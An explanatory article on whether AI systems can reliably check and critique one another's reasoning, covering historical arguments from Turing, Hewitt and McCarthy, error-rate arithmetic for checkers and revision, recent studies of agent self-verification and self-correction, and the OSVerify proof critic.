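# Whether AI systems can check and critique one another's reasoning, and how reliable they must be for it to work

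## Why capable AI must reason from information that is partly wrong

In mutual checking, AI systems examine one another's work for mistakes. One system, the generator, produces an answer, proof, computer program or plan, and another, the checker, accepts or rejects it. The two may be copies of one model, different models from one company, or systems with little in common, and they may swap roles between tasks. The practical reason for mutual checking is that AI systems now produce more than people can read. Some writers, including the engineer Eric Drexler, also hope to rely on it for part of the safety of very capable AI. But the checker makes errors too, so whether the final result gets more reliable depends on how often each system errs and how often they err together.

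If a good enough system could simply avoid mistakes, nobody would need any of this. The case that it cannot runs as follows.

1. A capable system has to take a great deal of information as given: what people and documents report, what instruments measure, and what the system itself concluded earlier.
2. Some of that information is false.
3. The system cannot verify all of it.
4. So some of its conclusions will be false, and something has to find and correct them.

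Some information is false, and an AI system cannot verify everything. If it used only what it had tested, it would know very little. Human scientists also rely on results they have not checked. A chemist who repeated every published measurement before using it would never get to her own experiments. *Societies of Minds*, by the philosopher Paul Thagard (1993), describes scientific communities as networks of communicating computers and draws on John Hardwig's account of how far research rests on trust, within research groups and across whole fields.

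The final step is probabilistic rather than strictly deductive, because a false input may play no part in a given conclusion, or may lead to a true one by luck. If each item a system uses is true with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a typical conclusion draws on twenty items, the chance that all twenty are true is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Nearly one conclusion in five would then rest on at least one false item. Not all of those conclusions will be wrong, but the system stores the wrong ones along with the rest and uses them as inputs to later work.

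### Turing's remark of 1947

In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, the mathematician Alan Turing addressed an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. Logicians had proved that, for certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually find the answer.

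Turing argued that machines should be treated as fairly as human mathematicians, who blunder when they try out new techniques and are given another chance. A machine could be made to give an occasional wrong answer where it would otherwise give none. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," and added that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

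Turing's argument differs from the one about unreliable information, though the two are easy to confuse. His machine's inputs are correct, and it errs because no method can answer every question it faces without sometimes being wrong. Perfect data would therefore not have made it infallible. The argument about unreliable information applies even to questions that a method could settle without error if its data were correct.

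In the lecture, Turing also advised programmers to have the ACE frequently test identities that should hold if all was well. When a test failed, the machine would stop and display a word on a row of neon bulbs to show which test it was. That word is a very simple critique, meaning a statement of what is wrong and where, rather than just a verdict of right or wrong. Turing had less faith in running the same job several times, rounding the numbers differently at random, and estimating the error from the spread of the results. He thought such estimates left much in doubt, wasted machine time, and gave no clue what to do if the errors turned out to be intolerable.

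### What a contradiction does in classical logic

False information often comes to light as a contradiction. Two sources disagree, or a new measurement conflicts with a stored conclusion. People live with this all the time. In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a contradiction does far more damage, because every statement whatever follows from it. Logicians call this explosion. Suppose that a database holds two conflicting reports about a bridge:

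1. The bridge is open, and the bridge is not open. (The two reports, taken together.)
2. The bridge is open, or the moon is hollow. (From the first half of line 1, since a true statement stays true when one adds an alternative to it.)
3. The moon is hollow. (From line 2, since the second half of line 1 rules out the open bridge.)

Each step looks harmless, but the database contained nothing about the moon, and the same three lines would also prove that the moon is solid. A program that reasoned this way would keep returning answers instead of crashing, and each answer would have a valid but worthless derivation.

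Researchers have developed several ways to handle contradictions. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief. When it finds a contradiction, it traces the reasons back to an assumption, then withdraws that assumption and whatever depended on it. Theories of belief revision address the general problem of restoring consistency while giving up as little as possible. Paraconsistent logics leave the contradiction in place and disallow one of the steps that lead from it to every other statement, which in the example is either line 2 or line 3.

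In non-monotonic logic, conclusions hold by default and can be withdrawn when new information arrives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the example of planning a children's party, where the planner can reasonably ignore earthquakes. McCarthy's version, circumscription, assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. *Comments on Carl Hewitt's "Organizational Semantics"* (McCarthy, 1987) includes an example from the logician Vladimir Lifschitz. An account holds 100, two cheques come in for 70 and 80, and the balance may not fall below zero. Assuming as few bad cheques as possible leaves two possibilities, each with exactly one bad cheque. The method limits the conflict to the two cheques but does not determine which one the bank should refuse.

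A simpler way to avoid contradictions is to be careful about what the database asserts. In *"Hidden" contradictions*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Dennis Hamilton (2013) doubted that inconsistent facts were a problem for logic at all, and saw a problem in how computers represent assertions that disagree. On that view, a database might record that one source reports the bridge open and another reports it closed. Those two records are consistent, but a driver approaching the bridge still has to decide which report to believe.

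### Hewitt, McCarthy and the nuclear plant

Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the search for consistency was hopeless. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, described an organisation's knowledge as many "microtheories", small idealised models that are each internally consistent, such as the axioms of arithmetic, a circuit simulation, or a spreadsheet of projected sales. Deduction works very well within a microtheory, but it cannot resolve conflicts between them. In his standing example, one microtheory implies that the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California is safe on a given date, another implies that it is not, and deduction cannot settle which to accept. Hewitt proposed that organisations of people and computers use what he called due process, in which they gather the competing beliefs and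 proposals, debate them, negotiate, and record how they reached the decision.

Two decades later, Hewitt (2008) made the point more strongly in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic*, arguing that contradictions in large information systems are everywhere and permanent. A large software system's documentation, code and descriptions of intended use all conflict. Such systems run with tens of thousands of known bugs and, he estimates, tens of thousands more that nobody has identified. Repairs introduce new inconsistencies in unknown places. Belief revision therefore doesn't help, because no consistent state is achievable. Hewitt wants the arguments for and against a proposition to be explicit, and he built a paraconsistent system, Direct Logic, to represent them.

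His worked example comes from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Sane airmen have to fly, airmen who fly are crazy, and crazy airmen do not have to fly. With a few more statements like these, one can derive both that the airman Yossarian flies and that he does not. In classical logic, one can then also derive from this contradiction that the moon flies an aircraft. In Direct Logic, a query about Yossarian returns both answers, joined by "but".

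The conclusion that the moon flies does not depend on the contradiction about Yossarian. It follows from three of Hewitt's statements: anything that neither has to fly nor flies is sane, anything sane has to fly, and the moon does not have to fly. Suppose that the moon does not fly. Then it is sane by the first statement and has to fly by the second, which contradicts the third. Hence the moon flies. The three statements are consistent with one another, and the error is a generalisation about sanity that is false of moons. A falsehood can therefore lead to false conclusions without contradicting anything on record, and a logic that tolerates contradictions offers no protection against such an error until a person or another system notices it and objects.

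Replacing true and false with probabilities does not obviously help either. Hewitt argues that a large system usually offers several ways to calculate a probability, and that one may give a result near 0 and another a result near 1. His example is weak. He points out that the present moment was very improbable beforehand and is certain now that it has arrived, but those two probabilities are based on different information. His stronger point is that facts in such systems depend on one another, which undermines any calculation that treats them as independent.

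In his 1987 comments on another of Hewitt's papers, McCarthy was friendly toward the project but blunt that he thought Hewitt was mistaken to dismiss non-monotonic methods. If each microtheory states its rules as defaults, which hold unless something is abnormal, then joining two opposed microtheories produces no contradiction, because allowing exceptions weakens both. Circumscription then yields the strongest conclusions that remain. McCarthy also sketched a logic of debate around the phrase "Yes, but", in which one debater adds a fact that supports an action by default, the other adds a fact that cancels the default, and the first may add another that restores it. He conceded that nobody had yet shown that these logics could do what Hewitt wanted, and that combining conflicting microtheories was a real and interesting problem.

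Hewitt took the correction seriously and worked through an example. He sent it to McCarthy in March 1990 in a message titled *the uses of Circumscription*, drawn from a longer paper. In the example, everyone agrees that a plant has trained operators and stands in an earthquake zone. One rule classes any plant with trained operators as safe, and another classes any plant in an earthquake zone as unsafe. To remove the contradiction, each rule gets an escape clause, which Hewitt calls a caveat. Two equally good readings remain: either the earthquake rule has an exception here and the plant is safe, or the training rule has one and the plant is unsafe.

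The utility now proposes a further rule, that training triggers the exception to the earthquake rule, because its operators have learned to handle earthquakes. If everybody accepted this and added no more rules, circumscription would yield the conclusion "safe". The opponents propose instead that an earthquake zone triggers the exception to the training rule. Neither side accepts the other's proposal, so the new rules get caveats too, and soon the parties are disputing the caveats on the caveats. They now also disagree about the exceptions that were meant to reconcile them.

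The example supports much of what each man claimed. The reasoning never explodes, and every stage shows exactly what the parties disagree about, which is more than Hewitt's 1986 paper suggested logic could achieve. But further deduction from the same material will never end the dispute. Evidence might, such as a realistic drill showing how the operators cope with the strongest earthquake expected at the site. McCarthy anticipated a similar problem, expecting his "Yes, but" model to fit debate inside a single mind better than debate between people, because people deny or ignore what their opponents assert. Whether a debate makes progress therefore depends partly on whether the debaters want the same thing.

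### Whether mathematics is exempt

Mathematics seems to be an exception to the argument from bad information. A mathematician derives theorems from axioms, without relying on testimony or measurements, and a formal proof checker, a program that tests each step mechanically, can confirm the derivation. Hewitt praised formal proofs because the text of a proof contains everything needed to verify it, so different people or machines can check it at different times and places, and each check adds to confidence. But he noted that proof checking is limited to a closed world, in which somebody has laid out the axioms and rules beforehand.

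Choosing and stating the theorem happen outside that closed world. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort lists of numbers, together with a formal proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that theorem. The proof is correct, but the theorem omits the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Inspecting the proof steps will not reveal the omission, because it concerns what the user wanted. Turing warned in 1947 that a machine interprets its instructions "without any sense of humour or sense of proportion", and that trouble follows unless people tell it exactly what they mean.

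Errors can also enter applied mathematics through measured inputs. A theorem about the load a bridge can bear, for example, relies on a table for the strength of the steel, and the measurement behind that figure could be wrong. Even in pure mathematics, judging whether a theorem is new or worth proving depends on a literature that contains mistakes. Mathematics still guarantees that the result follows from the inputs. This helps a great deal, because a checker then has to worry only about whether the inputs are right and how people interpret the result.

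### From checking oneself to being checked by others

An obvious response to partly wrong information is to have the system test its own knowledge. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Rich Sutton (2001) proposed the principle that a system can build up and keep knowledge only to the extent that it can test that knowledge itself. He reasoned that people must otherwise find and fix the system's errors, so it can never outgrow what they can monitor. Early chess programs followed rules that programmers had written for different kinds of position. As programmers added more rules, the rules interfered with one another and the programs became brittle. Programs that searched through possible moves replaced them, because a search tests each move by its consequences. Sutton saw the same weakness in Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, which could contain the statement that birds have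 wings but had no way to check whether they do.

Sutton noted that most systems that verify anything do so at only one level. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue verified its choice of move by search, but it could not search to the end of the game. It judged the positions where its search stopped using a scoring function that people had tuned, and it never assessed that function. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function.

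Deep Blue's case shows a limit of checking oneself that Sutton's essay does not cover, which is that a test that relies on a suspect belief is a poor test of that belief. If the scoring function had overrated some kind of position, the search would have relied on the inflated scores and confirmed the wrong move. A deeper search would only have moved the problem further from the current position, because the same function would still have scored the final positions. Another issue is trust, which Thagard raised. Individual scientists fall well short of Sutton's standard, since each believes many results that she has never tested. If anything meets the standard, it is the community, in which somebody else has tested those results or could test them.

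Researchers had tried to build that idea into software long before. William Kornfeld's *ETHER* (1979) describes a programming language in which many lines of work on a problem run at the same time. When the program sets a subgoal, it can also start "opponents", processes that try to show that the subgoal is unattainable. If an opponent succeeds, work on the subgoal stops. In *The Scientific Community Metaphor* (1981), Kornfeld and Hewitt held that scientific research succeeds largely because many people work at once and hold different views, and they adapted Ether to imitate some of this. Some processes put forward proposals, proponents look for support, and sceptics look for objections.

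The rule that a successful opponent halts the work is sound only if the opponent is right. A refutation can be conclusive in a logical puzzle, but one written by a language model may be wrong. Language models are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to write plausible continuations. A user can make one a checker by giving it the task and the generator's work and asking it to look for errors. Its reply is the verdict or critique, and developers can improve its checking by training it further on work whose errors they already know.

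Such a checker has two error rates. Its miss rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. If the checker accepts 5 of the wrong answers, its miss rate is 25 per cent; if it rejects 8 of the right ones, its false alarm rate is 10 per cent. Either figure alone can mislead, since a checker that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100 per cent.

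To work out these rates, an experimenter needs the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the systems under test. This is easy to get for a sum or a chess puzzle, but people disagreed about whether Diablo Canyon was safe.

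## What one check does to the error rate

A checker's miss rate and false alarm rate do not settle how reliable the accepted work will be, because that also depends on how often the generator was wrong in the first place. Write p for the generator's error rate, m for the checker's miss rate and f for its false alarm rate. Of all the outputs, the checker wrongly accepts a share pm and rightly accepts a share (1 − p)(1 − f). For a user who keeps only the accepted outputs, the error rate is therefore

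pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose m = 0.30 and f = 0.05, so the checker accepts 30 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 5 per cent of right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs from each of two generators.

| | Generator wrong 20% of the time | Generator wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 140 | 14 |
| Right outputs accepted | 760 | 931 |
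| Right outputs rejected | 40 | 49 |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | 7.3% | 0.64% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 22% | 78% |

The check cuts the error rate by a factor of about three in both cases. Before the check, the odds that an output is wrong are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by m/(1 − f), which is about 0.32 here whatever p is. Filtering therefore reduces the error rate whenever m + f is less than 1. A checker that flips a coin has m = f = 0.5, so it leaves the error rate unchanged.

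The same checker is usually right when it rejects an output from the weaker generator and usually wrong when it rejects one from the better generator. The better generator produces so many more right outputs than wrong ones that 5 per cent of the right ones outnumber 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Doctors who screen healthy people for a rare disease have the same problem. Losing 49 good outputs to stop 14 bad ones may not matter much if the generator can easily try again, but it matters more if a person has to investigate all 63.

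### Sending work back for revision

Throwing work away is wasteful, so many systems instead return a rejected output to the generator and ask for a new version. This brings in two more numbers. The repair rate, r, is the share of correctly detected errors that the revision fixes. The other number, h, is the share of false alarms in which the revision spoils an answer that was right. Accuracy then changes by

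p(1 − m)r − (1 − p)fh.

With the same checker, assume that revision fixes half of the detected errors (r = 0.5) and spoils half of the right answers that the checker rejects (h = 0.5). In 1,000 answers from the generator that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, revision fixes 70 of the 140 detected errors and spoils 20 of the 40 rejected right answers, so accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent. For the generator that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, revision fixes 7 answers and spoils about 24, so accuracy falls from 98 to about 96 per cent. Gains and losses balance when the generator's error rate is p = fh / (fh + (1 − m)r), where f is the share of right answers the checker rejects and m is the share of errors it misses. Here, p is about 6.7 per cent. Revision raises accuracy for any generator with a higher error rate and lowers it for any with a lower one.

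Whether a checker is reliable enough therefore depends on the generator it serves. To help the generator that errs 2 per cent of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, the checker would need a false alarm rate below about 1.4 per cent. For a generator that errs once in a thousand outputs, the limit is about 0.07 per cent. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the same condition for a single step that both checks and revises. If a generator is right 75 per cent of the time, the step improves accuracy only when the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than 3 times the share of right answers it spoils. If the generator is right 95 per cent of the time, the multiple is 19, so a step that spoils more than about 5 per cent of right answers will lower accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

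A checker can easily spoil 5 per cent of right answers. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a language model corrected its own transcripts of speech. When it worked from the text alone, it damaged between 12.8 and 31.9 per cent of the error-free drafts, depending on the set of recordings. When it also had the audio, it damaged only 1.0 to 2.6 per cent. These percentages correspond to the product fh, which is 2.5 per cent in the worked example. Raising fh to 12.8 per cent would move the break-even point from 6.7 to about 27 per cent. Some of the paper's percentages are rough, because they are based on few error-free drafts and include changes of spelling or punctuation as damage.

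Evidence also affects whether a model can repair its errors. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) applies similar accounting to statements about chemistry. If a detector flags a wrong statement without supplying the correct value, the model's chance of correcting it is just its chance of getting the fact right unaided. That chance is close to zero for an obscure fact the model never learned, so better detection of such errors doesn't improve accuracy.

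The calculations so far have kept m and f fixed while the generator improves, but measurements suggest that both change. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, whereas a strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from the mistake.

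If detection drops to 17 per cent, the miss rate is 83 per cent. With everything else in the revision formula unchanged, the break-even point rises from 6.7 to about 23 per cent. But the checkers also accepted right answers from strong generators somewhat more readily. If the false alarm rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent at the same time, the break-even point would be about 5.6 per cent. A developer who replaces the generator with a better one therefore has to measure the checker again.

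### Ten agents that check their own work

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured most of these quantities in terminal agents, which are language models that do computer tasks by typing commands and reading the results. Ten agents attempted each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1 three times. In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a proof and ran a program to check it, which rejected one step. The agent rewrote that step, and the revised proof passed.

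To find out whether such checks are right, the researchers needed to know the state of the work when the agent began checking. They had three language models read the record of each attempt and identify when a complete solution first existed. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the test's official grader on the result.

The agents checked their solutions 99.53 per cent of the time. When a check indicated an error, there was one in 92.65 per cent of cases. But the checks detected only 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired only 49.36 per cent of the errors they detected. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.52 per cent of the time.

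Alarms were much more trustworthy than passes largely because the tasks were hard. The first complete solution was wrong about 68 per cent of the time. The agents passed about 90 per cent of right solutions, so their false alarm rate was roughly 10 per cent. With p = 0.68, m = 0.39 and f = 0.10, the formula gives an error rate of about 48 per cent among passed solutions, which matches what the researchers found. If agents with the same m and f had been wrong only 2 per cent of the time, more than 99 per cent of their passes would have been right, but only about 11 per cent of their alarms would have been, compared with 92.65 per cent on these tasks.

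Checking and revising helped a lot because the first complete solutions had so many errors. Average accuracy rose from 32 per cent for those solutions to 57 per cent for the final ones. For GPT-5.5, the errors that it detected and repaired account for about 19 points of a 29-point gain. The study scored detection only in the first round of checks, so the rest of the gain presumably came from errors that the agent missed in that round and fixed later. All these figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. On 20 attempts that people had also labelled, the three language models that read the records agreed with the human labels between 77 and 87 per cent of the time.

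Stronger agents detected a smaller share of their own errors but repaired a larger share of those they found. GPT-5.5 detected 50 per cent of its errors and repaired 75 per cent of those, whereas the small Qwen3.5-9B detected 70 per cent and repaired 24 per cent. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. The stronger agents' errors do seem harder to notice, but not harder to fix. The comparison is imperfect because a strong agent's remaining errors come from harder tasks.

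Training can improve both checking and repair. Luo and colleagues let a small model produce a solution, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and trained the small model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. Across three small models, this raised the share of tasks solved by 10 to 17 percentage points.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

Much of the hope for mutual checking rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take enormous effort, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors and see whether they give the right number. A Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone who has a checker also has a generator, since they can propose candidates and test each one until something passes. The difference between generating and checking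 is the effort of the search, and whether that search can always be avoided is the P versus NP question in computer science.

The argument assumes an exact test. When the checker can only roughly judge quality, as with an essay or a research plan, choosing the candidate it rates highest raises the expected quality but guarantees nothing. For some tasks, the argument fails outright. Someone who does not know what year a treaty was signed cannot confirm a proposed year without looking it up. Other answers are hard to confirm because they claim that something is absent. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but to confirm that it has none, the checker must account for every input. This may partly explain why the terminal agents' alarms were so much better than their passes.

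A language model may not take a shortcut to checking an answer even where one exists. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, when checkers wrongly rejected a correct answer, their own solution contained a mistake 39 per cent of the time. A checker that works this way has to be good at solving the problem, so it loses the supposed advantage of the shortcut.

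Matrix multiplication, for example, has a shortcut for the checker, although *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a task without one. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found the shortcut in the 1970s. To test whether A times B equals C, the checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a few repetitions with new random columns will probably catch the error. For large matrices this takes far less work than multiplying A by B, but a model that redoes the whole multiplication gains nothing from the shortcut.

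To estimate how much checking helps on different tasks, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open language models on nine sets of problems. They computed "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the worked example, this gain is 12.7 points for the weaker generator and 1.4 for the better one. Verifier gain is a fairer measure than the checker's raw accuracy, because a checker that guesses is right about half the time, while a solver that guesses is usually wrong. Checking helped more with school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than with questions about common sense, science or social science. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, partly because models tend to accept their own errors.

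Researchers still disagree about whether models are better at checking facts than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment that found no such advantage on a set of factual questions. It attributes the result to the model having already learned those facts thoroughly, and disputes that the result applies to facts in general. Models can also be worse at checking than at producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, which specify what a program should output, than at telling which oracles were correct.

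### Correcting oneself without outside feedback

The hardest case for checking is a model that reviews its own answer with no new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent.

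As Reitich points out, GPT-4 at first got only nine of the sample's 200 questions wrong. Under the break-even condition, revision could have helped only if it had changed fewer than nine of the 191 right answers to wrong ones. But the small number of errors doesn't fully explain the result, because Llama-2, which started at 62.0 per cent and had many errors to fix, dropped to 43.5 per cent after one round. Models of that generation were poor judges of their own answers. A survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for the purpose, but found no success on general tasks when a model was simply told to review its answer.

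Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still cite this finding as a present limit of language models, though it comes from older models. Measurements on newer models do not support so broad a claim. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them. One task was satisfiability, in which the model must choose true or false for each variable to make a logical formula true. A proposed solution is easy to test, and every model improved. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76 to 94 per cent, as it corrected about 73 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97 to 100 per cent. By the break-even condition, a model that starts that high can improve only if it spoils almost none of its right answers.

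On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20 per cent of its wrong answers but changed about 38 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 35.0 to 34.5 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. That gain is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks, because a model that is wrong so often will correct some answers even by switching at random.

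Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a broader test with 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on questions about inferring causes from correlations. The break-even condition is strict when accuracy is already high. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers and spoiled only 31 of its 1,220 right ones, yet it ended up with four fewer right answers. On the reading questions, telling models more forcefully to change their answers increased the damage to right answers more than the repair of wrong ones.

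One remedy is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small program to predict from the first answer whether revising it would help. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the reading questions fell from 81 to 72 per cent when it revised every answer, but rose to 86 per cent when it revised only those the program picked. The program did badly elsewhere. On the questions about causes, it blocked revisions that would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56 to 84 per cent.

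Some reported gains may come from reformatting answers rather than correcting the reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that a second pass can put an answer into a form that the scoring program can read. This could apply to the largest GSM8K gain that Zhang highlights, in which Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17 to 43 per cent. That model normally scores far above 17 per cent on GSM8K, so many of its first answers may have been marked wrong for reasons other than bad arithmetic.

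Newer models also do much of their checking before they give an answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length first, often stop to question an earlier step. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of answers from Qwen3 models and 73 per cent from DeepSeek's reasoning models, against 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. According to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), many of these doubts concern correct steps, but some expose errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A separate review afterwards then has fewer errors left to find, which Lu and colleagues suggest is why the stronger models gained almost nothing from checking their own finished answers.

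*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a loop in which a model judges its answer, keeps it if it seems right, and otherwise finds the faulty step and tries again from there. The loop fixed more answers than it broke, but the model became worse at recognising right answers over successive rounds. This is partly to be expected, because a right answer stays in the loop only if the model has already misjudged it.

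Outside feedback can raise accuracy even when it is very limited. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, ran a computer algebra program alongside three open models as they solved mathematics problems. Whenever the two sides of an equation did not match, the system stopped the model, pointed out the mismatch, and let it continue from there without telling it the right step. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Qwen3-30B gained the most. The program flagged a mismatch in about half of its answers, and accuracy among those rose by about 10 points. Accuracy in the other half stayed the same. The program cannot detect a misread question or a poor choice of method, because every equation can still be true in those cases.

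## How AI critics of proofs and code work, and what they catch

A language model can search an ordinary written proof for mistakes that a computer algebra program cannot detect, such as a missing case, and describe what it finds. It may also report errors that do not exist or object to trivial flaws. Much of the work on AI critics aims to catch more real errors without raising more false alarms.

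### How OSVerify checks a proof

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a critic for proofs written in ordinary language. It is designed for research in which AI systems produce many proofs, few of them correct, and experts have time to read only some. Reading a wrong proof wastes an expert's time, but rejecting a correct one could lose a discovery. The researchers therefore set a limit, such as 5 per cent, on the share of correct proofs rejected (the false alarm rate), and try to reject as many wrong proofs as possible within it.

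The procedure has four steps.

1. A language model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is already very short. Counting the whole proof, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces of text.
2. For each piece, a model acting as the proposer reads the problem and the full proof, concentrates on that piece, and lists possible errors. Each entry names a claim or step and explains why it might sink the proof.
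3. A model acting as the validator takes one proposed error at a time, along with the problem and the full proof, and labels the error not real, minor or substantial.
4. The validator repeats each judgement 16 times. The share of "substantial" labels is that error's score. The proof's score is the highest score among its errors, since one fatal error is enough, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

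Suppose a step in a proof divides by a − b, and the proposer points out that a might equal b. The validator looks for anything that rules this out. If the theorem assumes that a and b differ, the error is not real. If the theorem is obvious when a = b, the proof has only left out a line, and the error is minor. If the theorem covers that case and the proof doesn't deal with it, the error is substantial.

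A single model that both proposed and validated errors would face conflicting demands. To catch the one bad step in a long proof, it should mention every suspicion, but a checker that acts on every suspicion rejects nearly everything. Separating the jobs lets the proposer list every suspected error and leave the validator to dismiss the false alarms. The validator must therefore confirm very few of them. If the proposer raises 20 errors in a correct proof, and the validator wrongly confirms each with probability 1 per cent, independently, the proof has an 18 per cent chance of rejection. To reduce that to 5 per cent, the validator could wrongly confirm only about one proposal in 390. OSVerify can also catch only the errors that the proposer raises, because the validator considers no others.

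The design depends on errors being easier to confirm than to find. The proposer has to search the whole proof without knowing what to look for, while the validator only has to answer a narrow question, such as whether a might equal b. Nie and colleagues point to earlier work in which language models often failed to locate a mistake in reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. They also measured the difference with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that they chose because it was fairly weak. Their score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad item as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole research-level proofs and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. Some of that gap may come from baseless proposals that are easy to dismiss. Some errors are also no easier to confirm than to find. If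 the proposer objects that a lemma is false, for example, the validator may need a counterexample.

### Single verdicts, votes and proposed errors

The simplest alternative is to ask a model once whether the proof is right, but that gives the developer no way to make the checker stricter or more lenient. With voting, the model judges the proof many times, and the developer sets the strictness by choosing what share of "reject" verdicts is enough to reject it.

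Voting cannot correct a model's tendency to reject some correct proofs more often than some wrong ones. Suppose a model rejects a certain wrong proof 30 per cent of the time and a terse but correct one 40 per cent of the time. More votes only estimate those percentages more precisely, and any threshold that rejects the wrong proof also rejects the correct one. In the experiments, voting results stopped improving as the number of votes grew.

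Nie and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of proofs. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify use competition-level problems, and FirstProof-Eval uses research problems that a group of mathematicians released in 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the size of each set. The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs that each method, running on gpt-oss-120b, rejected while rejecting at most 5 per cent of the right ones.

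| | Putnam100 (58 wrong, 50 right) | Hard2Verify (163 wrong, 37 right) | FirstProof-Eval (59 wrong, 35 right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Voting, 16 verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the single verdict produced so many false alarms that only accepting everything would have met the limit. On the research problems, voting let through about 64 of every 100 wrong proofs, and OSVerify let through about 42. If one proof in 20 were correct, an expert would read 20 proofs for each correct one with no filter, about 14 after voting, and about 9 after OSVerify.

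When OSVerify and voting had the same amount of computation on FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify rejected more wrong proofs at every budget tested. So although OSVerify makes many more calls to the model than 16 votes do, the extra calls don't explain its advantage. The size of the advantage varies with the model and the problems. With GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify, voting rejected 82.9 per cent of wrong proofs and OSVerify rejected 85.7 per cent.

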